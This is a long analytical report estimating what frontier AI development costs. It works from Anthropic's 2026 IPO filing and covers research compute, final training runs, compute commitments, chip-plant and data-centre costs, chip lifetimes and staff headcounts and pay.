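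Research and development expense is a wider measure than research compute because it also includes researchers' pay. Press accounts of the filing give the expense's growth, about fivefold in a year according to Tom's Hardware, but not its amount. The other reported figures do put an upper limit on it. Operating costs in the first half of 2026 were $16.98 billion. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and sales, marketing and payments to distribution partners cost about $3.1 billion, or 19 per cent of revenue according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. That leaves $11.5 billion for research and development and general administration combined.

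Anthropic's research programme therefore cost between $5.9 billion and $11.5 billion in six months (calculated from Tom's Hardware's and Hindustan Times' figures), an annual rate of $12 billion to $23 billion. The lower figure leaves out staff, and the upper one includes lawyers, accountants and other administration. This is the most relevant range in the accounts for a forecaster who wants the cost of building models without the cost of selling them. It covers the first half of 2026 and was probably out of date by the third quarter, when the total compute bill exceeded that of the entire first half.

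### The price of a final training run

Anthropic has not published the cost of its final training runs, so the best evidence is about OpenAI. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. The final runs of the models it released, such as GPT-4.5, took about $500 million of that, or about a tenth. Both amounts are outside estimates, not OpenAI's own figures.

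An outsider who knows roughly how much computation went into a model can price it with a formula that Denain and Wu used for two smaller developers:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations in the run}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

An operation here is one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point, abbreviated FLOP. Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours, so the whole fraction gives the number of chip-hours the run needs.

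A training run of $10^{26}$ operations needs about 112 million chip-hours at 25 per cent utilisation, on chips with a peak speed of $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, the figure Denain and Wu use for Nvidia's H800. At $2 an hour, that costs $225 million. Denain and Wu allow utilisation in pre-training to vary between 15 and 35 per cent and the hourly price between $1.50 and $3. Calculated from those assumptions, the cost of the same run ranges from $120 million to $560 million. The price of a final run is therefore uncertain by a factor of almost five even when the amount of computation is known exactly, and for most leading models that amount is also an estimate.

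Post-training also makes costs harder to estimate. Chips run at lower utilisation while a model generates practice answers, so each operation costs more. Pricing all of a modern model's computation as pre-training therefore gives too low a figure.

Denain and Wu matched each developer's spending in a year with models released up to one quarter later, since developers spend the money before the model appears. Their result is a share of spending, and the share of computation may be different. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during final runs, because engineers have to wait for results or repair failed jobs. Final runs may therefore account for more than a tenth of the operations that OpenAI's research chips carried out in 2024.

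The final run's share of the cost won't always be a tenth. It could fall if a developer tries more ideas before each release, or rise if it spends more on post-training the models it releases. The estimate for OpenAI is for 2024, when its yearly compute bill was a small fraction of what it is now. The estimate is strong evidence that the final run was a minor part of the cost at a leading developer, but much weaker evidence of the exact share at another company two years later.

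### Earlier estimates and the growth of training costs

The best-known estimate of what it costs to develop whole models predates these disclosures. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) added up the costs of hardware, energy and research staff for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, language models released between 2020 and 2023.

Because a developer can reuse its chips, they included in each model's cost only the chips' depreciation during its development. They then added the cost of electricity and the pay of the people who worked on the model, including equity (company shares).

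Staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost, energy only a few per cent, and hardware the rest. A model therefore costs more than its chips, though people often treat the two costs as the same. Equity was an important part of staff costs, and a company that pays in shares can have high labour costs without spending much cash.

Based on its accounts, Anthropic spent at most $11.5 billion on research, development and administration in the first half of 2026. At least $5.9 billion of that was compute, so staff and other expenses could have made up at most about half. This is consistent with the range from 2024 but does not confirm it, because the figures do not show how much of the remainder went to researchers.

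Cottier and colleagues also found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November) gives a higher current estimate for growth in training costs, 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost doubles about every six and a half months.

The rate fits the trends in computation and in chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which adds up to a factor of about 10,000 among the five largest models at any time. Meanwhile, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If computation grows fivefold and each unit of it becomes about a third cheaper, the bill grows about 3.4-fold:

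$$\frac{5}{1.49} \approx 3.4$$

The two inputs cover different periods, so the agreement with 3.5 is only a rough check. Chip price-performance hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips. In a year without a new generation, costs could rise almost as fast as computation.

These trends are based on estimates of the number of operations that went into each of several hundred models. Epoch AI's longer series starts in 2010 and shows growth of 4.4-fold a year, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to increased spending by developers. Its earliest entries are small image and speech models from universities such as Montreal, MIT and Bonn. The first used about $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ operations, which a single modern chip can do in under a second. Part of the growth since then came from large companies entering a field of university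 laboratories, which can happen only once. The series since 2020 is a better basis for forecasts because companies already dominated by then.

The cost of the final training run and spending on the wider programme appear to be growing at similar rates. Josh You estimates that compute spending rises fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, while Epoch AI's figure for training costs is 3.5-fold. If those rates are right, the ratio between the cost of a final run and a developer's total compute bill has not changed dramatically, although small differences would add up over several years.

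### OpenAI's compute bill

OpenAI has spent more on compute than Anthropic, but its figures are less detailed. If about a quarter of its 2024 compute spending went to serving models to users, as in the estimate Dwarkesh cites, the $5 billion of research compute implies total compute spending of almost $7 billion.

OpenAI has committed roughly $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Epoch AI describes this as about three times the company's 2025 budget, which is consistent with the $16 billion of cloud compute reported for 2025. OpenAI's compute spending rose about 2.4-fold in 2025 and should triple in 2026 if the company carries out its plan. The 2024 amount is an outside estimate, and the reported 2025 figure does not come from published accounts.

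The two companies' hardware is consistent with the gap in their spending. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and judged that Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute that year, less than half of OpenAI's reported total. For 2026, OpenAI has planned $50 billion, and Anthropic will reach $29 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third.

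None of this shows how much OpenAI is spending on research in 2026. If serving now takes half of its compute, as Dwarkesh supposes, OpenAI would be spending about $25 billion on research compute, five times the 2024 amount. If serving takes only a quarter, as it did in 2024, it would be spending about $37 billion. Both estimates rest on a guess about how OpenAI divides its compute, and a prospectus from the company could show they are wrong.

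### What Anthropic has promised to buy

The most widely quoted figures in Anthropic's filing are its purchase commitments, but published totals for them conflict. Much of the confusion arose because Anthropic left the total blank in October, so reporters had to add up the contracts themselves and differed on what to include.

Seven contracts have a stated dollar amount. The table uses Tom's Hardware's list, with Google's contract at the higher amount that Rijo found in the amended filing:

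| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $161.2 billion | five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | No, except after a default |
| Google | about $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
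| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | 2034 | In part |
| Total | about $644 billion | | |

With Google's original $114.5 billion, the total is $637 billion, which would explain press reports of more than $600 billion. Under two further arrangements without fixed prices, Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's AI chips, which suppliers would deliver between 2028 and 2031, and more than $20 billion for AMD hardware. Adding those to the October contracts gives Tom's Hardware's total of $782 billion to $807 billion. The top of that range matches MarketWatch's figure, which IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports.

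Reuters had published a lower figure of $518 billion in September, based on an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus and covering about a decade. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters said that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 per cent of that spending or would owe it regardless of how much compute it used. Reuters' figure also used a different reporting basis from MarketWatch's, so the gap between the two figures does not show how much Anthropic's spending commitments grew.

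On 2 November Anthropic supplied the missing figure, $895.4 billion, and eight days later it raised it to $900.9 billion. The new total is about $250 billion more than the seven contracts in the table. It excludes deals without a fixed price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so the Google and AMD estimates cannot account for the difference.

Long leases on data centres are the most likely explanation. Anthropic's total covers data centres as well as computing power and equipment, and some of the payments run until 2045, nine years after the last of the seven contracts ends. Anthropic has also begun installing its own chips in rented buildings, under a scheme called Anthropic Direct.

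The timing of the payments supports this. RTTNews reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, which leaves $449.3 billion for later years. If the cost of each of the seven contracts is spread evenly over its term, and payments to Broadcom, Nscale and Lambda mostly start in 2027, the contracts would cost roughly $440 billion up to the end of 2030 and $200 billion afterwards. They would therefore account for nearly everything due by the end of 2030 but less than half of what is due later. The assumptions are rough, so the close match up to 2030 may be partly chance, but the pattern suggests that most of the missing $250 billion falls in the 2030s and 2040s, as payments on long leases would.

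The largest defensible total also includes the deals without a fixed price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts these at $150 billion to $175 billion, which would bring the sum to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion. That is a forecast of payments that depend on what suppliers deliver, not an amount Anthropic owes today.

Even the $900.9 billion is not an ordinary debt. Suppliers bill for most of the compute only as they deliver it, and in 2027 Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI contract, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. The Broadcom leases and the minimum payments to Google and Amazon are much firmer commitments. Anthropic would owe those minimums even if it had no customers and didn't use the chips.

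Yearly payments are more useful than the total for comparison with other projects. Anthropic says $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter level. The remaining $381 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $117 billion a year (calculated from Observer's and RTTNews' figures). Tom's Hardware reached a similar figure by estimating that five of the largest contracts will together cost $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity.

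These payments would mean a sharp slowdown from recent growth. If Anthropic's compute spending kept rising fourfold a year from its third-quarter level, it would exceed $90 billion in the year to September 2027 (calculated from You's figures), compared with the $70.7 billion already committed. The company can make up the difference by signing more contracts or by renting short-term at higher prices. Its commitments are best read as a minimum for future spending. Minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, had already risen from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $314 billion by the time of the November filing.

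Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called compute the company's greatest business dilemma, according to Dagens PS. Anthropic usually reserves compute 12 to 18 months ahead. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away or pay short-term prices, as it did in the third quarter. If it orders too much, it could overstretch its finances.

The commitments pay for serving customers as well as research. If compute continued to be split as it was in the first half of 2026, about two-thirds would go to training, research and internal use. That would be about $47 billion of the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, though dividing future payments this way is speculative. The full $900.9 billion is more than the price of developing better models, because it also covers nearly two decades of buildings, electricity and customer service.

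## Putting the two costs on the same basis

A forecaster can put the price of a chip factory on the same yearly basis as a developer's compute bill in five steps:

1. Choose the unit. It could be one plant, one company's spending in a year, or one generation of models. A company-year is the most practical, because companies report by the year and because research done for one model also helps the next.
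2. Separate assets from yearly spending. In their 2024 study of training costs, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the final training run used up only $40 million of hardware value and energy. Mixing up the two would put the cost of the run wrong by a factor of 20.
3. Annualise the assets, which means converting their price into equal yearly payments.
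4. Adjust for inflation, or for the size of the economy, if the projects belong to different years or countries.
5. Remove double counting.

The fourth step makes no difference to the ratio between two projects in the same country and year. It also matters little over short periods when costs are rising fast. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues stated hardware costs in 2025 dollars in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and still found that the cost of the leading systems had grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019. Inflation matters much more over the five decades of Rock's law.

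Share of national output is the better measure of what a country could afford. The world's AI capital expenditure of nearly $1 trillion a year equals about 3 per cent of American output, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A $28 billion plant costs less than 0.1 per cent of one year's American output (calculated from Epoch AI's figures).

### The yearly cost of a chip factory

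The formula for annualised capital cost is the one a bank uses to set the payments on a fixed-rate loan:

$$A = K \times \frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

$A$ is the annualised capital cost, $K$ is the price of the asset and $n$ is its useful life in years. $r$ is the yearly return that investors expect, written as a fraction (0.10 for 10 per cent). After $n$ payments of $A$, the owner has recovered the price and earned the return. The part that multiplies $K$ is called the capital recovery factor. At a 10 per cent return, it is 0.264 for an asset that lasts five years, 0.163 for ten years and 0.117 for twenty.

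A plant's tools and its building last for different lengths of time, so each needs its own calculation. Take the $28 billion estimate for a 2-nanometre plant and assume that tools make up 75 per cent of it, or $21 billion, and the building the other $7 billion. With a 10 per cent return, a 20-year building and tools that last five years, the yearly cost in billions of dollars is:

$$21 \times 0.2638 + 7 \times 0.1175 \approx 6.4$$

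If the tools last ten years, it falls by a third:

$$21 \times 0.1627 + 7 \times 0.1175 \approx 4.2$$

The other assumptions matter less. If the tools last five years, the plant costs $5.6 billion a year at a 6 per cent return and $7.4 billion at 15 per cent. The split between tools and building has even less effect. Quartz reports that Samsung set aside $11 billion of a $17 billion budget in Texas for equipment, or about 65 per cent. Applying that share to the $28 billion plant gives $5.9 billion a year.

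Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal use of Claude in the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives about $11.9 billion a year, which equals the yearly capital cost of 1.9 plants if the tools last five years and 2.8 if they last ten. The 2.8 figure may be more accurate, since leading plants tend to stay profitable for more than five years.

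The comparison is not quite fair, because Anthropic mostly rents its compute, so its bill also covers the cloud company's electricity, upkeep and profit, while the figure for the plant includes only capital. Cottier and colleagues found that training runs cost about twice as much when priced at public cloud rates as when they added up the owner's hardware and energy costs. If Anthropic's suppliers charged the same mark-up, its $11.9 billion would buy about $6 billion worth of compute at cost, which equals 0.9 or 1.4 plants. That correction is probably too large, since big developers negotiate lower prices than the public rates.

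Adding the plant's running costs would also narrow the gap, though electricity would contribute little. A large plant can draw 100 megawatts, according to Quartz. Drawing that much power all year would cost $73 million, or about 1 per cent of the capital charge, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American industrial price that Epoch AI uses in its data centre model. Wages, chemicals, water and spare parts would add more.

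Construction time is a larger omission. The formula treats the plant as productive from the day its owner pays for it, but a new plant takes three to five years to reach full output. If the owner spends the money an average of two years before production starts, the yearly cost at a 10 per cent return rises from $6.4 billion to $7.7 billion.

The $11.9 billion figure is for early 2026. If research and internal use took the same share of Anthropic's much larger third-quarter compute bill, they cost about $26 billion a year by then, as much as four to six plants. Part of that increase came from expensive short-term rentals, so the number of chips grew less than the bill.

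### What a one-gigawatt data centre costs

A data centre is physically more like a chip factory than a compute bill is, since both are buildings full of expensive machines. Published prices for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity range from $35 billion to $60 billion. The low figure is from the broker Bernstein, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein put the cost of each cabinet of Nvidia's GB200 chips at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure.

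Nvidia had told investors that a gigawatt of data center capacity would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought the company was probably looking ahead to later chips, and a newer estimate supports this. Foxconn, which assembles the cabinets, expects a gigawatt of Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The site would hold up to 3,557 cabinets at about $9.1 million each, while Bernstein's figures imply about 5,900 cheaper cabinets. The amount of equipment in a gigawatt and its price therefore change with each generation of chips.

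Anthropic's financing provides a check based on actual deals. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of debt that will buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, which use AI chips designed by Google. Separate project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centres for Anthropic to use, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The projects' owners may also have put in their own money, so the buildings could cost more.

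| Source of the figure | Total per gigawatt | Computing hardware | Building and other infrastructure | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | $35 billion | $20 billion | $15 billion | outside estimate |
| Foxconn | up to $47 billion | $32 billion | $15 billion | supplier's estimate |
| Anthropic's financing | about $45 billion | up to $34.5 billion | at least $10.6 billion | reported debt |
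| Nvidia | $50 billion to $60 billion | not stated | not stated | supplier's estimate |

The splits and the total for Anthropic's financing are calculated. Hardware makes up 58 per cent of the cost on Bernstein's figures, 69 per cent on Foxconn's and about 76 per cent in Anthropic's case. Some of what Bernstein lists as infrastructure may be network equipment that ages with the chips, and counting it as hardware would bring Bernstein's split closer to the other two. The split between machines and building is therefore much the same for a data centre as for a chip factory.

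The same formula gives the yearly cost. A 20-year life is reasonable for the building, since the lease at Lake Mariner, one of the sites for Anthropic, runs for ten years and allows two extensions of five. With a 10 per cent return, the life of the chips has a large effect:

| Useful life of the chips | Bernstein's $35 billion data centre | Foxconn's $47 billion data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $9.9 billion a year | $14.7 billion a year |
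| 5 years | $7.1 billion a year | $10.3 billion a year |
| 7 years | $5.9 billion a year | $8.4 billion a year |

These are calculated capital costs and leave out electricity. Epoch AI's model puts the cost of a typical gigawatt site at $8.5 billion a year, including electricity, upkeep, staff and taxes. At that price, Anthropic's $11.9 billion would pay for about 1.4 gigawatts. The model uses recovery factors of 0.24 for servers and network equipment and 0.13 for the building.

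Electricity is a small part of the total. Epoch AI's assumptions about power use and prices imply a bill of about $0.6 billion a year. Foxconn's figure is $1.3 billion, which is still only about an eighth of its data centre's annual capital cost if the chips last five years.

Foxconn's data centre costs 1.7 times as much to build as the $28 billion chip factory. If the data centre's chips and the factory's tools both last five years, the data centre costs 1.6 times as much per year. The ratio rises to 3.5 if the chips last three years and the tools ten, and falls to 1.3 if the chips last seven years and the tools five. A forecaster could therefore move the ratio a long way towards a preferred answer by choosing the lifetimes.

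### How long AI chips stay useful

People disagree about those lifetimes partly because they affect reported profits. Writing off $32.4 billion of hardware over three years instead of six raises yearly depreciation from $5.4 billion to $10.8 billion, although the owner pays the same cash for the chips.

Epoch AI based the server life in its model partly on large cloud companies' depreciation disclosures. Its recovery factor of 0.24 corresponds to a life of five to six years at ordinary rates of return (calculated). Anthropic's lease on its TPU systems runs for five years. Foxconn expects hardware depreciation of $7.8 billion a year, about six times the power bill, which would write off its cabinets in just over four years.

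The argument for assuming a shorter life is that new chips improve quickly. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses value at the rate that performance per dollar improves. At that rate, a chip is worth 72 per cent of its original price after one year, 38 per cent after three and 20 per cent after five (the last two figures are calculated from their rate). They ignored breakdowns because these seemed to reduce value much less than improvements in new chips did.

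New chips also do more work with the same electricity. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers' performance per watt improved 1.34-fold a year. After five years at that rate, new chips could do more than four times as much work per watt. An owner who cannot get more electricity might replace old chips that still work.

People who argue that chips have longer useful lives can reply that a chip worth a fifth of its original price may still earn more than it costs to run. Electricity is cheap compared with the hardware, so an owner with spare power has little reason to switch old chips off. The market in 2026 supports this view. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent that year, whereas steady depreciation would have lowered it. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, the older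 of xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2.

But those prices reflect a shortage, which can end within the life of a chip. If supply caught up with demand, rents would fall and the oldest chips would lose customers first. Five years is a sensible central assumption because the lease and Epoch AI's model both point to roughly that figure, but estimates should also include results for three and seven years. In Epoch AI's model, a three-year life raises the yearly cost of a gigawatt from $8.5 billion to about $13 billion, and a seven-year life lowers it to about $7 billion.

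### Counting the same money twice

Part of what a developer pays for compute passes through the cloud company and the chip designer to TSMC, which spends some of it on new plants. Adding the developer's compute spending to the capital expenditure of the cloud company and TSMC would count some of the same dollars three times.

Probably only a small share of the money spent on a data centre ends up as investment in chip factories. According to Bernstein, the chip designers Broadcom and AMD expect sales of roughly $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. Suppose a designer sells $16 billion of chips for a $35 billion data centre and pays a quarter of those sales, or $4 billion, to TSMC for making them. TSMC has been spending about a third of its revenue on capital expenditure, so about $1.3 billion would go into plants and equipment, or about 4 per cent of the data centre's cost. The quarter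 is an assumption, because designers do not publish how much of each product's sales goes to the manufacturer.

An overlap of that size only slightly distorts a comparison between a developer and a factory, but the overlap between a developer and the company it leases from is far larger. For Anthropic's TPU systems, for example, lenders provide the $34.5 billion, an equipment company spends it on the hardware, and Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Adding the loan, the purchase and the lease together would count the same machines three times.

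The safest rule is to count each asset only once, with the, question deciding where. An estimate of what a developer must pay should use the developer's bill and ignore what its suppliers spent. If the question is how much the whole industry is building, the estimate should count purchases of chips and buildings and leave out rent. Epoch AI similarly measures frontier developers by the compute they use rather than the compute they own, so Colossus 1 counts toward Anthropic's total once Anthropic rents it, even though xAI owns it.

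### What else the assets can do

Two assets with the same yearly cost can carry very different risks. Compute is relatively flexible. If a research project fails, its chips can serve customers instead, provided there is enough demand. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, holds daily meetings to divide compute between model development, internal use and customers, according to the podcast interview *Krishna Rao* (Invest Like the Best, 2026). The company uses Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips interchangeably.

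That option has become more valuable. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic earned $0.40 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The rise also makes research more expensive in one sense, because the company could have used the chips that run experiments to serve paying customers, and the compute bill does not include that lost revenue.

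Colossus 1 shows that a disappointing research asset can still be useful. Its mixture of chip generations made it inefficient for training xAI's Grok models, since all the chips in a training run must keep pace with one another. Serving models requires less coordination, and Tom's Hardware describes the site as workable for running Anthropic's. But xAI was lucky that another developer was short of compute. If demand for AI fell everywhere, many owners would be trying to rent out their chips at once.

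A chip factory can switch quickly between chip designs that use the same process, but its machines and clean rooms have few uses outside chipmaking. Its owner therefore depends on overall demand for chips, while an AI developer can also move its compute between its own research and sales. Investors should want a higher return from a plant without committed customers, which would raise $r$ in the formula and increase the plant's yearly cost.

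Lenders have priced part of this risk for AI hardware. They accepted 5.75 per cent interest on most of the debt for Anthropic's TPU systems because Broadcom has promised to support that debt if Anthropic stops paying. They wanted 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion without that support. Those who lent the $4.5 billion are also repaid after the other lenders, so Broadcom's promise doesn't account for all of the difference. If Anthropic defaulted, they would rely heavily on the hardware's resale value.

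## Counting the people on both sides

TSMC employs more than 90,000 people and Anthropic about 5,300. These figures leave out the people at builders, equipment makers, contractors and cloud companies, who do much of the work the two companies depend on.

### The people behind a chip factory

The largest workforce at a new plant is the temporary one that builds it. More than 10,000 construction workers had helped build TSMC's Arizona site by the end of 2022, according to EP&T's *TSMC chip fab underway in Arizona* (2022). NIST, the American agency that published the company's subsidy commitments, expected the projects there to create more than 20,000 construction jobs and more than 6,000 permanent manufacturing jobs. The construction figure is cumulative, so it is higher than the number of people on site on any one day. TrendForce reports that TSMC has said the $100 billion expansion it announced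 in March 2025 will create another 40,000 construction jobs over four years.

TSMC's first Arizona plant employs about 3,000 people. The company expects to need 6,000 once the third plant opens around the end of the decade, according to Axios, or an average of 2,000 per plant. The first may need more because it also houses managers and engineers who will serve the others. Taiwan News reports that the March 2025 expansion should bring the total to 12,000. These plans predate the further $100 billion TSMC announced in July 2026.

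Construction workers outnumber permanent staff but stay for less time, so the permanent staff probably contribute most of the on-site labour over a plant's life. If each of the 20,000 construction workers in NIST's figures spent a year on the site, construction would take 20,000 person-years. The 6,000 permanent employees would contribute 60,000 person-years over ten years. The one-year stay is an assumption.

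A plant's own staff can't run it without help from the rest of the company. TSMC said it had to send more than 1,000 skilled workers from Taiwan to finish the first Arizona plant on time. When the site had 2,200 employees, about half were from Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *50% of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan, despite recent controversies*. Early American recruits trained for 12 to 18 months at a working plant in Tainan, according to GPEC's *TSMC hires first recruiting class of 250 employees*. Much of what they had to learn can't be fully written down. A newcomer with 3,000 good engineers but no parent company would be much worse off than TSMC Arizona.

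The whole company is therefore a better match for an AI developer. TSMC has more than 90,000 employees, according to its 2025 sustainability report, cited in TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*. The first Arizona plant employs only about 3 per cent of that number.

Suppliers add many more people. In 2022, EP&T reported that the first two Arizona plants would create 10,000 high-tech jobs, 4,500 of them at TSMC. The most important supplier is ASML, the Dutch company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet scanners. An undated list in Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* gives ASML 44,027 employees, almost half as many as TSMC. Only some of them should be added to TSMC's total, because ASML also supplies other chipmakers.

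### Headcounts at AI developers

Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, about 170 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It had about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), so its workforce grew about 5.6-fold in 21 months.

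The latest figure for OpenAI is less certain. In March 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, reported that OpenAI had 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*.

Older estimates of OpenAI's staff vary by a factor of two. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025) gives about 7,400 for 2025, relying largely on market-research firms whose methods can include collecting LinkedIn profiles. Media reports gave about half as many, and the Financial Times' later figure of 4,500 suggests they were closer. The market-research data was more accurate for Anthropic. The paper's estimate was 2,300, while the growth rate in Anthropic's prospectus implies just under 2,000 in September 2025.

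Google DeepMind had around 5,600 employees in March 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier, according to The Information's *Google DeepMind* (2025). Woo's *Google DeepMind* (2025) gave the same number in September, by which time it may have been out of date. Heninger and Kidd put the number at 6,700, while Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) estimated 4,013 in March 2026. Revelio's estimate may cover only the legal entity DeepMind Technologies and miss people whom other parts of Google employ.

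DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is much smaller. Heninger and Kidd found too little data to estimate a trend, but their latest count for it was below those for the other three companies. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists roughly 200 contributors to one of the company's main models, including some who labelled data or worked on business matters. This is an author list, not a staff count, but it gives the order of magnitude of the company's size.

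| Group | People | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC's first Arizona plant | about 3,000 | 2025 | reported |
| TSMC's first three Arizona plants | 6,000 | around 2030 | plan |
| TSMC, whole company | more than 90,000 | 2025 report | reported |
| ASML | 44,027 | undated | reported by a data site |
| Anthropic | about 5,300 | September 2026 | reported |
| OpenAI | 4,500 | March 2026 | press report |
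| OpenAI | 8,000 | end of 2026 | plan, from a press report |
| Google DeepMind | about 5,600 | 2025 | press report |
| DeepSeek | roughly 200 | December 2024 | contributors to one model |

Headcounts at these companies cover different things. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of AI companies, points out that many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind. It also looks for counts of full-time, permanent staff, which leave out part-time data contractors, so a company that hires its own labellers will seem to use more labour than one that buys the same work from outside.

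Job advertisements show roughly how new hires divide between research and sales. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified open roles in early March. Research made up 12 per cent of them at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs, including engineers who help customers use the products, made up 31 per cent at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI. Google's sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so researchers should make up a larger share of DeepMind's staff.

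Denain and Hutcheson report that OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, or 3 per cent of the total. Their figures imply about 700 openings overall, of which only about 50 were in research. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and openings reflect a company's growth rather than its existing staff, so multiplying Anthropic's 5,300 employees by 12 per cent would not reliably give its number of researchers. The advertisements do suggest that recent growth in headcount overstates the growth in research staff.

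These headcounts can grow at their present rate for only a few years. Heninger and Kidd projected that Anthropic would have about 11,000 employees in July 2027, and its growth since they made the projection still supports that figure. The same method gives 2.4 million employees in 2033 and 600 billion in 2047, and they presented the last figure as ridiculous.

### What the staff cost

Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). Divided among 5,300 employees, the 2026 figure comes to $322,000 each for the quarter, or about $1.3 million a year. Teknófilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* (2026) notes that 5,300 was the headcount at the end of the quarter. The average over the quarter was lower, perhaps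 4,700 if staff grew steadily, which would raise the yearly cost to almost $1.5 million per employee.

Most of Anthropic's personnel cost for the quarter was share awards, which came to about $1.1 billion. The rest, which includes salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, comes to about $460,000 per employee a year (calculated from TechRadar's figures). TSMC's average pay and benefits are $136,000, so an Anthropic employee costs more than three times as much without share awards and more than nine times as much with them.

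Anthropic's third-quarter figure also excluded a large part of what it had promised its employees. Some of their restricted stock units, which are promises of shares once certain conditions are met, depended on the company going public. *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars* (2026) reports an estimated one-off charge of $8.2 billion on the day of the listing and another $24.1 billion over about two years. That $24.1 billion averages about $3 billion a quarter, nearly three times the third-quarter cost of share awards.

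Employees' gains are larger still. At the end of June, the shares covered by Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than the option holders would have to pay for them, according to IBTimes UK. After the company set its offer price at $83 a share in November, the data firm Hill.com estimated that about 5,100 employees each held more than $1 million of shares and 600 held more than $100 million. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ* relays these estimates from CNN. The other shareholders bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company, and Anthropic does not pay it out of its revenue. A government laboratory, or a company whose shares nobody expects to rise, would have to offer its recruits much more cash.

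Even one person's pay for a year can be misleading, because awards may fall in a different year. Dario Amodei's 2025 pay package was worth nearly $18 million, including $654,167 in salary. Finance chief Krishna Rao received $720,250, but he had received 14 million options the year before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

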